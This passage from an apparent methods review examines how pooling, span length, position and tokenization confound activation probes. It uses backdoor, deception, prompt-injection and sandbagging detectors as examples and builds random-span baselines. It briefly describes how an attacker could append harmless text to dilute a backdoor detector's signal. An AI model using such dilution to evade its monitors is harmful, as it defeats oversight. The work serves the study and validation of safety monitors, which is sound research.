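### Short signals and long averages

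Taking the maximum can detect a short signal that an average would hide. Suppose both classes have spans of the same length, and one token in each positive span scores, on average, 5 standard deviations above the rest. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC of the average is 0.79 for 20-token spans, 0.64 for 100 tokens and 0.51 for 10,000. The AUROC of the maximum is about 0.99 or higher for 20 and 100 tokens, and about 0.9 for 10,000.

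*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) measured this dilution in a backdoor detector. The detector uses speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the main model's output diverges from the draft model's predictions, so it rejects more of the proposed tokens. The detector averages these acceptance decisions rather than activations, but averaging dilutes the signal in the same way.

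For one backdoor with a short, fixed response, acceptance was near zero for the first few tokens and had recovered by the sixth. An attacker could dilute this signal by making the model continue with harmless text. Over four backdoors, the mean acceptance rate of the whole response had an AUROC of 0.97 without a harmless tail and 0.54 with a tail of 200 tokens. The AUROC for the first eight tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Reading a fixed window avoids both dilution and the length bias of a maximum, but it only works if the researcher knows where the signal will be.

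Wen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they averaged over several queries. Averaging five queries raised the AUROC from 0.93–0.97 to 1.00 when all of them contained the trigger, but averaging 100 could hide a single triggered query. They recommend running several window sizes at once and raising an alarm when any of them does. This takes a maximum over window sizes, so three sizes with a 1% false alarm rate each can have a combined rate of up to 3%.

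*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from activation probes. The team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them only on short prompts and chose the thresholds without using long ones. They then tested the probes on long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

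MultiMax takes the highest token score for each of its heads (sets of learned weights) and adds these scores. Another rule takes the highest value of an exponential moving average, a running average that weights recent tokens most.

| Pooling rule | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
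| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Maximum of exponential moving averages | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention pooling | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The rules performed fairly similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the mean missed nearly every attack, while MultiMax caught them all but also flagged almost half of the harmless prompts. Attention pooling flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most long attacks, which is what dilution would produce, although Kramár and colleagues write that it "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts". A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. That fits the calculation for adding up several maxima, but MultiMax results also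 varied a lot between training runs.

The pattern fits both the dilution of averages and the length bias of maxima, but the experiment does not isolate length. The long prompts included code repositories that the short ones lacked, and some of that code may have resembled an attack. Some of the misses may also have occurred because the thresholds were not adjusted for long prompts. Taking the maximum of rolling attention averages over 10-token windows kept both kinds of error low without training on long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

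*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) also found an advantage for maximum pooling on long answers, in tests of probes for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Maximum pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six settings. On one model, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points with a limit of 256 tokens per answer to 12.1 points with a limit of 1,024. The prompts and the mix of labels also changed between the two limits, so length may not be the cause. Answers with errors may also have been longer, which would have favored maximum pooling because it tends to give longer answers higher scores.

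For deception, the evidence favors averaging. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared eight monitoring methods on five datasets, using the probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One method averaged the token scores over the whole response, and another took the highest score. In one dataset, the researchers had surrounded the deceptive claims with many honest ones to dilute the average. Full averaging was still one of the two strongest methods overall, with an average AUROC of 0.94 for the best probe. The other was a language model given the probe's scores along with the text. The researchers found that the probes recognized deceptive responses well but deceptive statements poorly, so the highest score in a response may not fall on the lie.

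McKenzie and colleagues found a similar result for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best across six test datasets, and taking the maximum score came close on only one, a set of medical dialogues. They suggest that specific words may indicate the stakes in those dialogues, while in the other datasets the label depends on the whole conversation.

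Some comparisons also put the maximum at a disadvantage by taking the probe's direction from last-token activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which used such a direction, the maximum did worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. This shows that the direction transfers poorly to other tokens, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on all tokens would fail.

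Dilution can matter even in short texts, depending on which tokens the average includes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens from 20 domains. Using the last token's score gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, taking the maximum gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. Averaging over only the model's response gave 0.932.

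## How do a span's position and surrounding text create a difference?

A researcher can avoid the length effects by taking the same number of tokens from every text. But a 20-token span from the start of an answer still differs from one at the end in its position and in the text before it, and a probe can detect both differences. Suppose a researcher takes the last sentence of each deceptive answer, where annotators usually found the lie, and the first sentence of each honest answer. A probe could separate these spans without detecting deception.

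### Position

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much activations depend on position. They ran thousands of texts through several models and split each activation into four parts:

activation = overall mean + position part + text part + remainder.

The position part is the average activation at that position over all texts, minus the overall mean. The text part is the average over all positions in that text, minus the overall mean. The position part changed smoothly along the text, following a curve that spanned only about ten dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the position part's size relative to the centered activations was about 0.8 in GPT-2 but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, the newest model tested.

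GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to the input at each position. Llama 2 uses rotary position embeddings, which encode only the distance between two tokens, but its activations still depend somewhat on absolute position. Even models without position encoding learn absolute position, as Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They suggested that a model can estimate a token's position from the number of tokens before it.

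In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) traced the effect of absolute position on attention scores to two sources in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. One is that each token divides its attention among itself and all earlier tokens, so the attention weights depend on how many tokens precede it. The other is the first token, which can attend only to itself and whose activation influences later tokens. The effect was strongest in the first five tokens and small after the first 25. Probes use activations rather than attention scores, but these results suggest that spans near the start of a text are the most affected by position.

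### How pooling amplifies a small shift

Suppose a linear probe's token score rises by an average of 0.002 standard deviations per position, and the spans of one class start 100 positions later than those of the other. The average token scores of the two classes then differ by d = 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging over the span leaves this difference unchanged but reduces the noise. For normally distributed scores and spans with an effective length of n, the AUROC is

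Φ(d√(n/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Correlation between token scores | 1 token | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 for neighbors, halving with each further step | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 at every distance | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

A shift that is barely detectable in one token can therefore separate the classes well after pooling, unless a shared topic or style keeps the noise from averaging out.

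Unequal span lengths can also produce a difference in position. If every span starts at the first token of the answer, the midpoint of a 400-token span is 150 positions later than that of a 100-token span.

If the exact positions of the spans predict the class no better than chance, position alone cannot separate the classes, no matter how many tokens the researcher averages.

### Sentence boundaries

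A selection rule may end every span of one class at a period but cut the spans of the other class mid-sentence. If a period scores 3 standard deviations above an ordinary token, and scores are otherwise independent and equally noisy, last-token pooling separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.98. Mean pooling dilutes the period's effect, so the AUROC is 0.68 for 20-token spans and 0.58 for 100-token spans. The position effect, in contrast, grows with span length because it shifts every token's score.

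Dropping the period removes most of this difference, but the tokens just before it may still reveal that the sentence is about to end. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well probes could predict the upcoming tokens of a model's written reasoning from its current activation. The correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for each of the next two tokens.

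### Traces of earlier text

Left-to-right models use causal attention, so each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Deleting the text before a span can therefore change all of the span's activations, while deleting the text after it leaves them unchanged.

If a trigger appears at token 50, the activations for a span from token 100 to token 120 can contain information about it, even though the span doesn't include the trigger. Some detectors rely on this. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect signs of malicious instructions hidden in the input. They use only the activation of one token from the chat template, recorded after the model has processed the input and before it writes anything.

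The trace can fade with distance. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) tested models that reason in a series of vectors instead of words, with a separate probe for each of six reasoning steps. The first probe detected 887 of 1,000 triggered examples, and the sixth detected 563. False alarms stayed between 83 and 94 per 1,000. A random span from a triggered text may therefore contain a strong trace, a weak one or none, depending on its position.

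If a model's tokens cannot attend to later text, the activations for a span before the trigger cannot contain a trace of it. When the two classes of text differ only in whether the trigger was inserted, the activations before it are the same in both. If a probe can still tell the classes apart using spans from before the trigger, the texts must differ in some other way, or the rules for selecting spans must differ. This reasoning fails for models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to the whole text.

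When the model itself writes the trigger, such as a lie in its answer, earlier activations cannot contain an effect of the trigger, but they can contain information that predicts it. For specific words, such predictions don't seem to reach far. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's upcoming tokens in general text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes were no longer clearly more accurate than a baseline that used only token frequency, at every layer of all three models.

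### Length and progress

Broader properties of the coming text, such as its length, can be detectable much earlier. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model would write. One probe used only the activation at the last token of the prompt. On five collections of math problems, science questions and trivia, its average error was 12% to 43% lower than that of always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math problems, it was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the median. A regression on the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of this improvement, so part of the signal may reflect the type of question.

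A second probe estimated the number of remaining tokens at every position in the answer. It beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them, it also beat a simple countdown from the first probe's estimate by more than one token, so activations during the answer often add information that was not available at the start. For Llama on the math problems, the probe's error was 35 tokens, compared with 67 to 68 when the same kind of probe was trained on shuffled targets. The researchers excluded answers that reached the 1,024-token limit, which removed up to 37.5% of Llama's answers on one dataset, so the results may not hold for long answers.

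In Qwen3-4B's math answers, the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining rose by an average of 72.8 when the model wrote "Wait", while it fell by 0.7 at other tokens from similar positions. Position therefore cannot explain the jump. However, Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned to respond to the word "Wait" itself.

Cutting every answer to its first 20 tokens may not remove a length confound. If deceptive answers tend to run to 300 tokens and honest ones to 150, the activations at those 20 tokens could already reflect this difference. Spans at the same position can also differ in how close they are to the end of the answer.

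Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, measured relative progress by training linear probes to predict which tenth of a written chain of reasoning a token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and were most certain near the beginning and the end. On chains longer than any in the training data, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. The researchers caution that the probes may partly rely on token position and typical lengths rather than on progress toward a solution. Either kind of information would be enough for a span-based probe to separate opening spans from closing ones.

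### The overthinking study

Some results hold up when researchers control for position. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a probe could detect when a model starts overthinking, which means continuing to reason after it has found the correct answer. Position could confound such a probe, because all of the redundant tokens in a response come after all of the useful ones.

The researchers took responses to math problems written by one model, QwQ, marked where the first correct solution ended in each, and ran the texts through another model, Qwen3-8B. From each of 61 responses, they took the last 20 tokens before this boundary and the first 20 after it. They trained a linear probe to classify each token separately, without pooling, and tested it only on responses held out from training.

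| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations | 85.9% |
| Position only | 50.3% |
| Activations with position removed | 86.4% |
| Activations of position-matched tokens | 86.1% |
| Activations around boundaries taken from other responses | 48.5% |
| Words and word pairs only | 63.4% |
| Activations with wording removed | 84.6% |

The position-only classifier used each token's index, its relative position in the response and the response's length. To remove position, the researchers predicted the activations from these three features with a linear regression and kept only what the regression could not predict. For the matched test, they grouped tokens by relative position and took equal numbers of useful and redundant tokens from each group.

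The position-only classifier probably scored at chance because the two windows are next to each other. The redundant tokens come only 20 positions later on average, in responses that could run to 8,192 tokens. Given the limit described above, pooling each window is also unlikely to create a large position effect, although a more flexible position-only classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

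A linear regression removes only the linear part of the position effect, and Song and Zhong found that position follows a curve. The test with boundaries from other responses avoids this problem because it compared windows with the same layout, 20 tokens before and 20 after, at places where no transition from useful to redundant reasoning was expected. The probe detected no difference at those places.

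The end of a solution also has typical wording, such as "Therefore, the answer is". Using the words alone gave 63.4% accuracy, so the choice of boundary introduced a difference in wording, but removing that difference lowered the probe's performance only slightly. Wang and colleagues also compared the ends of correct solutions with the ends of incorrect ones, which use similar phrases. The original probe gave the tokens after correct solutions an average score of 0.80 and those after incorrect ones 0.36, with an AUROC of 0.89. A new probe trained on this comparison reached 0.87 across 725 boundaries, while a classifier that used only the words reached 0.54. Only 29 of these boundaries followed incorrect solutions, so the estimate is less certain than one would expect from 725 boundaries. The AUROC was 0.85 within the 11 responses that contained both kinds of boundary, where differences between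 problems cannot explain the result.

### Controls with position-based labels

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, controlled for position differently. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. Some of these copies made the model answer correctly. A linear probe predicted from a single activation whether copying it would lead to a correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks. But activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so the probe might have relied on position.

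For one control, the researchers gave all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing positions. The AUROC was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. This probably understates how well a probe can separate early spans from late ones, because random labels require it to distinguish neighboring positions. For another control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The AUROC was then only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. Each of the 50 real probes beat this control, though the real probe for Qwen on one task reached only 0.52.

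Researchers who write their own test texts can prevent the problem. In one experiment in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), the prompts list objects and the boxes that contain them, and the objects change places at random from prompt to prompt. The position therefore doesn't help a probe predict the object.

### Tokenization and discarded tokens

The same annotation can select different activations in different models. Wang and colleagues tokenized the same texts separately for each model and transferred the labels to the new tokens, so a 20-token window may cover different words in two models. Within one model, names, code and text in less common languages often break into more tokens than ordinary English does. If one class contains more of them, its spans tend to have more tokens than the other class's spans with the same number of words, and a fixed-length token window tends to cover less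 of its text.

Annotators usually mark spans by character, and a token may extend past the edge of a span. For example, a period and the line break after it may form a single token. The code then has to include or exclude the whole token. Such details can reverse a result, as a mishandled newline did in one published probing study.

Discarding the first token also has different effects in different models. Ruscio and colleagues point out that the Llama and Mistral tokenizers automatically put a special start token before the text, while Qwen's does not. Dropping the first token removes this fixed marker in Llama but may remove an actual word in Qwen. Dropping that word doesn't remove its influence on later tokens. When the researchers varied only the first token of a prompt, they found that, for two Qwen attention heads, its identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component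 of the head's output 64 positions later. If the texts of one class tend to start with a different word, later spans may therefore still reflect that difference.

Discarding tokens can also change which texts remain in the sample. If a researcher drops the first 25 tokens of every text and then needs 20 more for the span, the sample loses all texts shorter than 45 tokens. When one class has more short texts, it loses more examples, and those that remain may no longer be typical of the class.

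## How is a random-span baseline built, and what does it show?

A random-span baseline repeats the analysis on random, unannotated spans from the same documents. The researcher keeps each document's class label and pools, trains and tests as before. If the annotated spans give an AUROC of 0.93 and the random ones give 0.91, the probe can separate the classes almost as well without the passages that supposedly contain the property.

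Random spans are useful partly because some standard controls are hard to apply to spans. One common control gives every word a random label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes probes for names, which often consist of several words, and the researchers found it "not obvious" how to extend this control to multi-word spans. They compared their models with randomly initialized copies instead.

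### The procedure

The researcher runs the model once on each full document and stores the activations of all tokens. Each draw then takes five steps.

1. For every annotated span, choose a random span in the same document that overlaps no annotated span, following stated rules for length and position.
2. Apply any further selection steps that the annotated spans went through.
3. Pool the activations by the same rule and give the result the document's label.
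4. Fit a new probe on the random spans from the training documents, choosing the layer and other settings again by the original method.
5. Compute the AUROC on the random spans from the held-out documents.

Repeating this B times gives a null distribution of B scores, the range to expect if the annotated spans are no more informative than other spans in their documents.

The second step matters when spans are selected by more than annotation. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) labeled passages of written reasoning by their function. It dropped passages longer than 300 tokens and cut the remaining ones longer than 50 to a 50-token window around the token with the highest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what to write. A random baseline for this study should draw spans with the passages' original lengths and then cut them the same way. Otherwise, only the annotated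 windows would center on points of unusual uncertainty.

Choosing the layer again in every draw keeps the comparison fair, because picking the best of several layers raises the score even without a signal. If each layer's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 5 independent layers averages 0.55 and the best of 32 averages 0.58. Real layers are correlated, so the increase is smaller, but the null distribution still has to include it. *verified knowledge extraction from language models relations*, a pilot study on the forum LessWrong, reports two methods that looked like clear successes, but both successes disappeared when the random baseline included a search over as many options as the researchers had tried.

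Each draw should contain one random span per annotated span. Combining all the draws into one training set would give the baseline far more data than the original probe had.

All spans from one document also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. They share a topic and a style, so a probe trained on one span may use those features to predict the label of another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered a model's written reasoning and used probes to predict how the model would continue. Keeping all continuations of the same question on one side of the split changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The leak was small there, but researchers have to make the grouped split to measure it.

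Another problem is that some documents are too short to fit a second span as long as the annotated one. A 60-token answer with a 40-token annotated span, for example, has only 20 tokens left. If the researcher drops such answers from the baseline, they should also recompute the original AUROC without them, so that both scores come from the same sample.

Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether certain regions of a genome coincide more often than expected by chance. In *Exonic enhancers are a widespread class of dual-function regulatory elements*, the researchers moved each region to a random place on the same chromosome, matching its length and chemical composition, and repeated this 10,000 times. They caution that the test is less sensitive in small genomes, where there is little space to shuffle the regions. *regioneR*, a software package for such tests, offers several ways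 to randomize regions and lets the user exclude parts of the genome. A random-span baseline involves similar choices, such as whether spans may include the prompt or cross sentence boundaries, so a paper that uses one should state them.

### How many draws?

The p-value compares the original AUROC with the null distribution:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one)/(B + 1).

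If 3 of 99 null scores are at least as high as the observed one, p is 4/100, or 0.04. Without the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator, p would be too low by about 1/B and could be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that even a test of all possible permutations could not give a p-value of zero, so a random subset of them cannot justify one.

With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 draws per control, so p could not fall below 0.048, and a probe had to beat all 20 to reach the 5% level. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared selected windows of layers, rather than tokens, with 30 or 50 random windows of the same width. For the small model pythia-70m, the selected window beat the typical random window in all 17 cases, with a median ratio of 1.82, but it never beat enough of the random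 windows to bring p below 0.05.

*Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that a test at the 5% level can have a false positive rate of exactly 5% with 19, 99 or 999 draws. More draws make the p-value more precise. According to a formula in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, estimating a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 draws. That many draws is usually feasible for linear probes, because the language model does not have to run again.

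The mean and spread of the null scores are worth reporting too. Noël gives both for all his controls, along with the number of draws, and always uses more than one. Only 3 of his 11 results for evaluation awareness and refusal exceeded the floor set by his controls by more than two standard deviations.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for permutations under certain conditions. For random spans it is an approximation, because it assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the annotated spans are like one more random draw. This assumption fails if annotators mark whole sentences while random spans start mid-sentence. The rule against overlap also treats the annotated spans differently, since random spans may not overlap them but may overlap random spans from other draws.

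The p-value accounts only for the choice of spans. All draws use the same documents, so a small p-value does not show that the result would hold for new documents.

### Measuring the confound or removing it

To measure the confound, a researcher should preserve each class's distribution of span lengths and positions. To place a random span in a positive document, she can copy the length and starting position of an annotated span from another positive document, and try again if the new span overlaps the document's own annotated span. She does the same within the negative class. The baseline then retains any advantage from length or position.

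This fails when every annotated span in a class has the same position. If the annotated span is always the last sentence, no other span in the document has that position, so only trigger-free documents can provide a comparison there.

The researcher removes the confound by drawing span lengths and positions for both classes from the same distribution. If the random-span AUROC is 0.77 with the original distributions and 0.55 with the shared one, length and position account for most of the separation in random text. Correcting the main result requires matching the annotated spans too, for example by pairing positive and negative spans of similar length and position and discarding the rest.

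*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) shows how to report such a correction. The researchers matched two groups of responses by the combined token count of question and response. They fixed the matching in advance, reported the imbalance before and after it, and calculated intervals by resampling questions within the matched set.

Another option is to compare only pairs of similar length when calculating the score. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) did this for a hallucination detector that uses a model's confidence in its words rather than its activations. The detector rates each response by its least confident stretch of adjacent words. Like a maximum, this gives longer responses more chances to look suspicious. On 8,142 pairs of hallucinated and accurate responses whose word counts differed by at most a factor of 1.25, the detector ranked 52.31% correctly,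 only slightly better than guessing. A version that used the two least confident words anywhere in the response ranked 43.43% correctly.

*Learning to Read Out* matched random tokens to the real ones on several properties, including frequency and character length, and relaxed the match when no suitable token existed. If matches for spans were often relaxed, the differences that matching was meant to remove would return, so the results should include how often this happened.

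A random-span baseline is hard to interpret if it neither preserves nor equalizes the span-length distributions of the two classes. Suppose deceptive answers have 300 tokens and honest ones 150, while their annotated spans have 100 and 20. Taking a random third of each answer gives spans of 100 and 50 tokens. With maximum pooling, independent scores and no signal, the annotated spans have an AUROC of 0.83 and the random ones 0.67. This gap arises only because the random spans differ less in length between classes, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the annotated spans contain a signal.

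### Crossing the spans with the trigger

A researcher can use random spans to test whether the location matters and trigger-free data to test whether the trigger matters. Combining the two gives a design with four cells, and she trains a new probe for each. Suppose she is testing a probe for a codeword, and the annotated passages are longer in messages with the codeword than in those without it. She makes the trigger-free data by replacing the codeword with an ordinary word, and she chooses random spans that preserve each class's lengths and positions. The following AUROCs are hypothetical.

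| | Annotated span | Random span |
|---|---|---|
| Codeword present in the positive class | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Codeword replaced | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Replacing the codeword lowers the AUROC for annotated spans from 0.93 to 0.78. The messages and spans are otherwise the same, so part of the original probe's performance comes from the codeword. But 0.78 is well above chance, which shows that much of the separation is possible without the codeword.

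With the codeword present, annotated spans score 0.93 and random spans score 0.81. Without it, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, so the annotated spans' advantage comes mainly from the codeword. If annotated spans had scored 0.90 without the codeword and random spans 0.77, that could have meant the annotators chose passages with distinctive wording.

The random spans score 0.81 with the codeword and 0.77 without it. This difference could come from a trace of the codeword in later activations or from noise.

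The score of 0.77 involves neither the codeword nor the annotated passages. It could come from pooling spans of different lengths or from differences between the messages as a whole. Equalizing span lengths and positions in this cell would help distinguish these two explanations.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine trigger-free data with random spans in this way. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* comes close to the cell with annotated spans and no trigger. It examined probes meant to detect attacks on AI agents, including malicious banners. A scrambled, meaningless banner with a matching appearance could be as easy to distinguish from a clean screen as the malicious one. When the researchers compared the two banners directly, the probe did not reliably separate them. They caution that this doesn't prove the probe ignores content, but a high AUROC against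 clean screens cannot show that it recognizes an attack.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) used random positions as a baseline, without pooling. The researchers measured how similar each token's activation was to a probe for a person or a US state. Similarity peaked near mentions of the concept, compared with the random positions.

### Why the differences are not shares

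In the hypothetical table, the original AUROC is 0.43 above chance, and replacing the codeword lowers it by 0.15. AUROC is not additive, so this drop does not mean that the codeword accounts for about a third of the signal.

If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.93 means the class averages are 2.09 standard deviations apart, and 0.78 means they are 1.09 apart. If the codeword and the confound affect the same feature, their distances add, so the codeword alone would produce a distance of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.76. If they affect independent features that the probe combines optimally, the squared distances add, and the codeword alone would produce an AUROC of 0.90. Both values are higher than the 0.65 obtained by adding the 0.15 difference in AUROC to chance (0.50).

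Some studies subtract a control score from the real one. Mehrafarin and Konstas call the difference selectivity. The study of African languages subtracts the score of a randomly initialized model to estimate how much knowledge a trained model encodes. Such differences can help compare probes under similar conditions, but they don't show what fraction of a score comes from each source.

The differences also need confidence intervals, which a paired bootstrap can provide. The researcher draws held-out documents with replacement until she has as many as in the original test set, including each document's scores from all four cells every time it is drawn. She then recalculates the AUROCs and their differences, and repeats the resampling and recalculation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each difference is its confidence interval. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*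 reports such intervals for the differences between pooling rules, with a correction for testing several at once.

Pairing matters a lot because the cells share documents. With 100 documents per class, AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.77 each have a standard error of about 0.03. If their errors were independent, the difference of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.045 and could easily be noise. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.02. The bootstrap treats the trained probes as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the choice of training set.

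### Can random spans contain real signal?

One objection to the baseline is that a high random-span score may reflect a real signal. A trigger can leave traces in later activations, and some properties, such as deception, may concern the whole response. Parrack and colleagues tested probes that recognize deceptive responses better than deceptive statements. With such a probe, random spans might score nearly as high as the annotated lies. That result would be evidence against the claim that the probe locates lies, but not against the claim that it detects deceptive responses.

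Nearby spans are especially likely to contain the same information. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used activations from before, at and after the point where the reasoning changed. Removing any one of these positions lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the other two contained nearly all the useful information. Leaving a gap between the annotated and random spans reduces the information they share, and researchers can choose the size of the gap by plotting the probe's score against the distance from the trigger.

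In a model that reads from left to right, spans before the trigger have no carry-over from it, so they can be used to measure the confound cleanly in inputs that contain the trigger. Their activations should match those from the trigger-free version except for rounding errors, and a larger difference suggests a bug in the code.

But these spans come from earlier positions than the annotated ones. If triggers usually appear late, random spans before them come from the middle of the document at the latest, while random spans in the negative class could come from anywhere. The researcher should take the negative spans from the same positions as the pre-trigger spans. Even then, the baseline doesn't cover the later positions where the annotated spans are. For those, she needs trigger-free versions of the documents, with spans at the same positions as in the originals. Comparing the two versions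 after the trigger's position then shows how much the trigger contributes there.

This is harder when the model writes the text that follows. Replacing the trigger and running the model again may produce a different answer, with different spans. The researcher can instead feed the model the original answer after the changed prompt. However, if the trigger made the model write insecure code, that code remains in the answer, and a probe may detect it.

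Even without carry-over, a random-span score can be high because pooling separates spans of different lengths, because the classes' documents cover different subjects, or because one class uses a different format throughout. Equalizing length and position removes most effects of pooling but leaves the differences in topic and format.

To separate format from the property, a dataset needs documents with different combinations of the two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* includes both benchmark-style and casual prompts in each class, test and deployment. A probe trained on all four groups cannot predict the class from format alone. With only the usual two groups, benchmark-style test prompts and casual deployment prompts, random spans from the two classes would still differ in format.

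### Deleting random spans

A researcher can also delete a random span, rather than probe it, and measure how much the score changes. The LessWrong post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* used this method on a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. Deleting the prompt tag that identified the user as free-tier lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88.

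The author concludes that the probe detected the tag instead of a belief about monitoring, but offers to retract this if the random deletion was not a fair match. Even if the match was fair, the result may not support this conclusion. If the two kinds of prompts differed only in the tag, deleting it made them identical, so the AUROC had to be 0.50 even if the probe detected a genuine belief that the model formed by reading the tag. The random deletion shows only that shortening the prompt was not enough to cause the drop.

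The same control would help interpret larger deletion studies. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing text that revealed a behavior lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Deleting equal amounts of other text would show how much of this drop comes from disrupting the input.

### The audit of proxy labels

Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, used random deletions to study a similar problem in scores computed from text. Researchers often validate a score against a proxy, an easily obtained substitute for the label they care about. If the score and the proxy come from the same span, they may agree only because they depend on the same words.

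In one example, two models answered each prompt in XSTest, a dataset for studying refusals. The score measured how much the first 50 characters of their answers differed in wording. The proxy checked those characters for refusal keywords and recorded whether the models differed. The score predicted the proxy with an AUROC of 0.985, but its AUROC was only 0.592 for predicting whether one model refused and the other didn't, judged from the full answers. The models' standard opening phrases affected both the score and the proxy.

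To remove the shared text, Weon and Kang kept the score fixed and applied the proxy rule only to the rest of the answer. The AUROC fell to 0.693, leaving a gap of 0.101 to the AUROC for actual refusals, with a bootstrap interval from −0.059 to 0.255. They also ran a permutation test, shuffling the new proxy labels among pairs with the same judged label to see how large a gap the judged labels alone could produce. This gave p = 0.011. The two results are compatible because the interval describes uncertainty about the size of the gap, while the permutation test tests for any association beyond what the judged labels explain.

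A more controlled experiment used HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and changed only the length of the opening. At 50 characters, the score's AUROC was 0.184 higher for the proxy than for correctness. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. The 50-character score also predicted the proxy in the rest of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.634, although it predicted correctness no better than chance. Text outside a span can therefore carry some of the same information as the span, so an AUROC of 0.5 can be the wrong baseline. The gap that the permutations produced also differed between datasets, with a 95th percentile of 0.014 for this experiment and 0.148 for JailbreakBench, another dataset about refusals.

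Weon and Kang then deleted the opening phrases and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of characters at random places, averaged over 20 random seeds. The effect was large on OR-Bench, a third refusal dataset.

| What the score predicts on OR-Bench | Original AUROC | Opening phrases deleted | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the opening | 0.866 | 0.596 | 0.042 |
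| Keywords in the rest of the answer | 0.765 | 0.447 | 0.024 |

Deleting the opening phrases barely changed the AUROC for actual refusals, from 0.517 to 0.521, so the phrases produced most of the score's agreement with the keywords and none of its agreement with actual refusals. On XSTest, the deletion also lowered the AUROC for actual refusals, from 0.592 to 0.428, so that result is less clear. On HotpotQA, it lowered the AUROC for the proxy in the opening by only 0.031, and much of the association remained unexplained.

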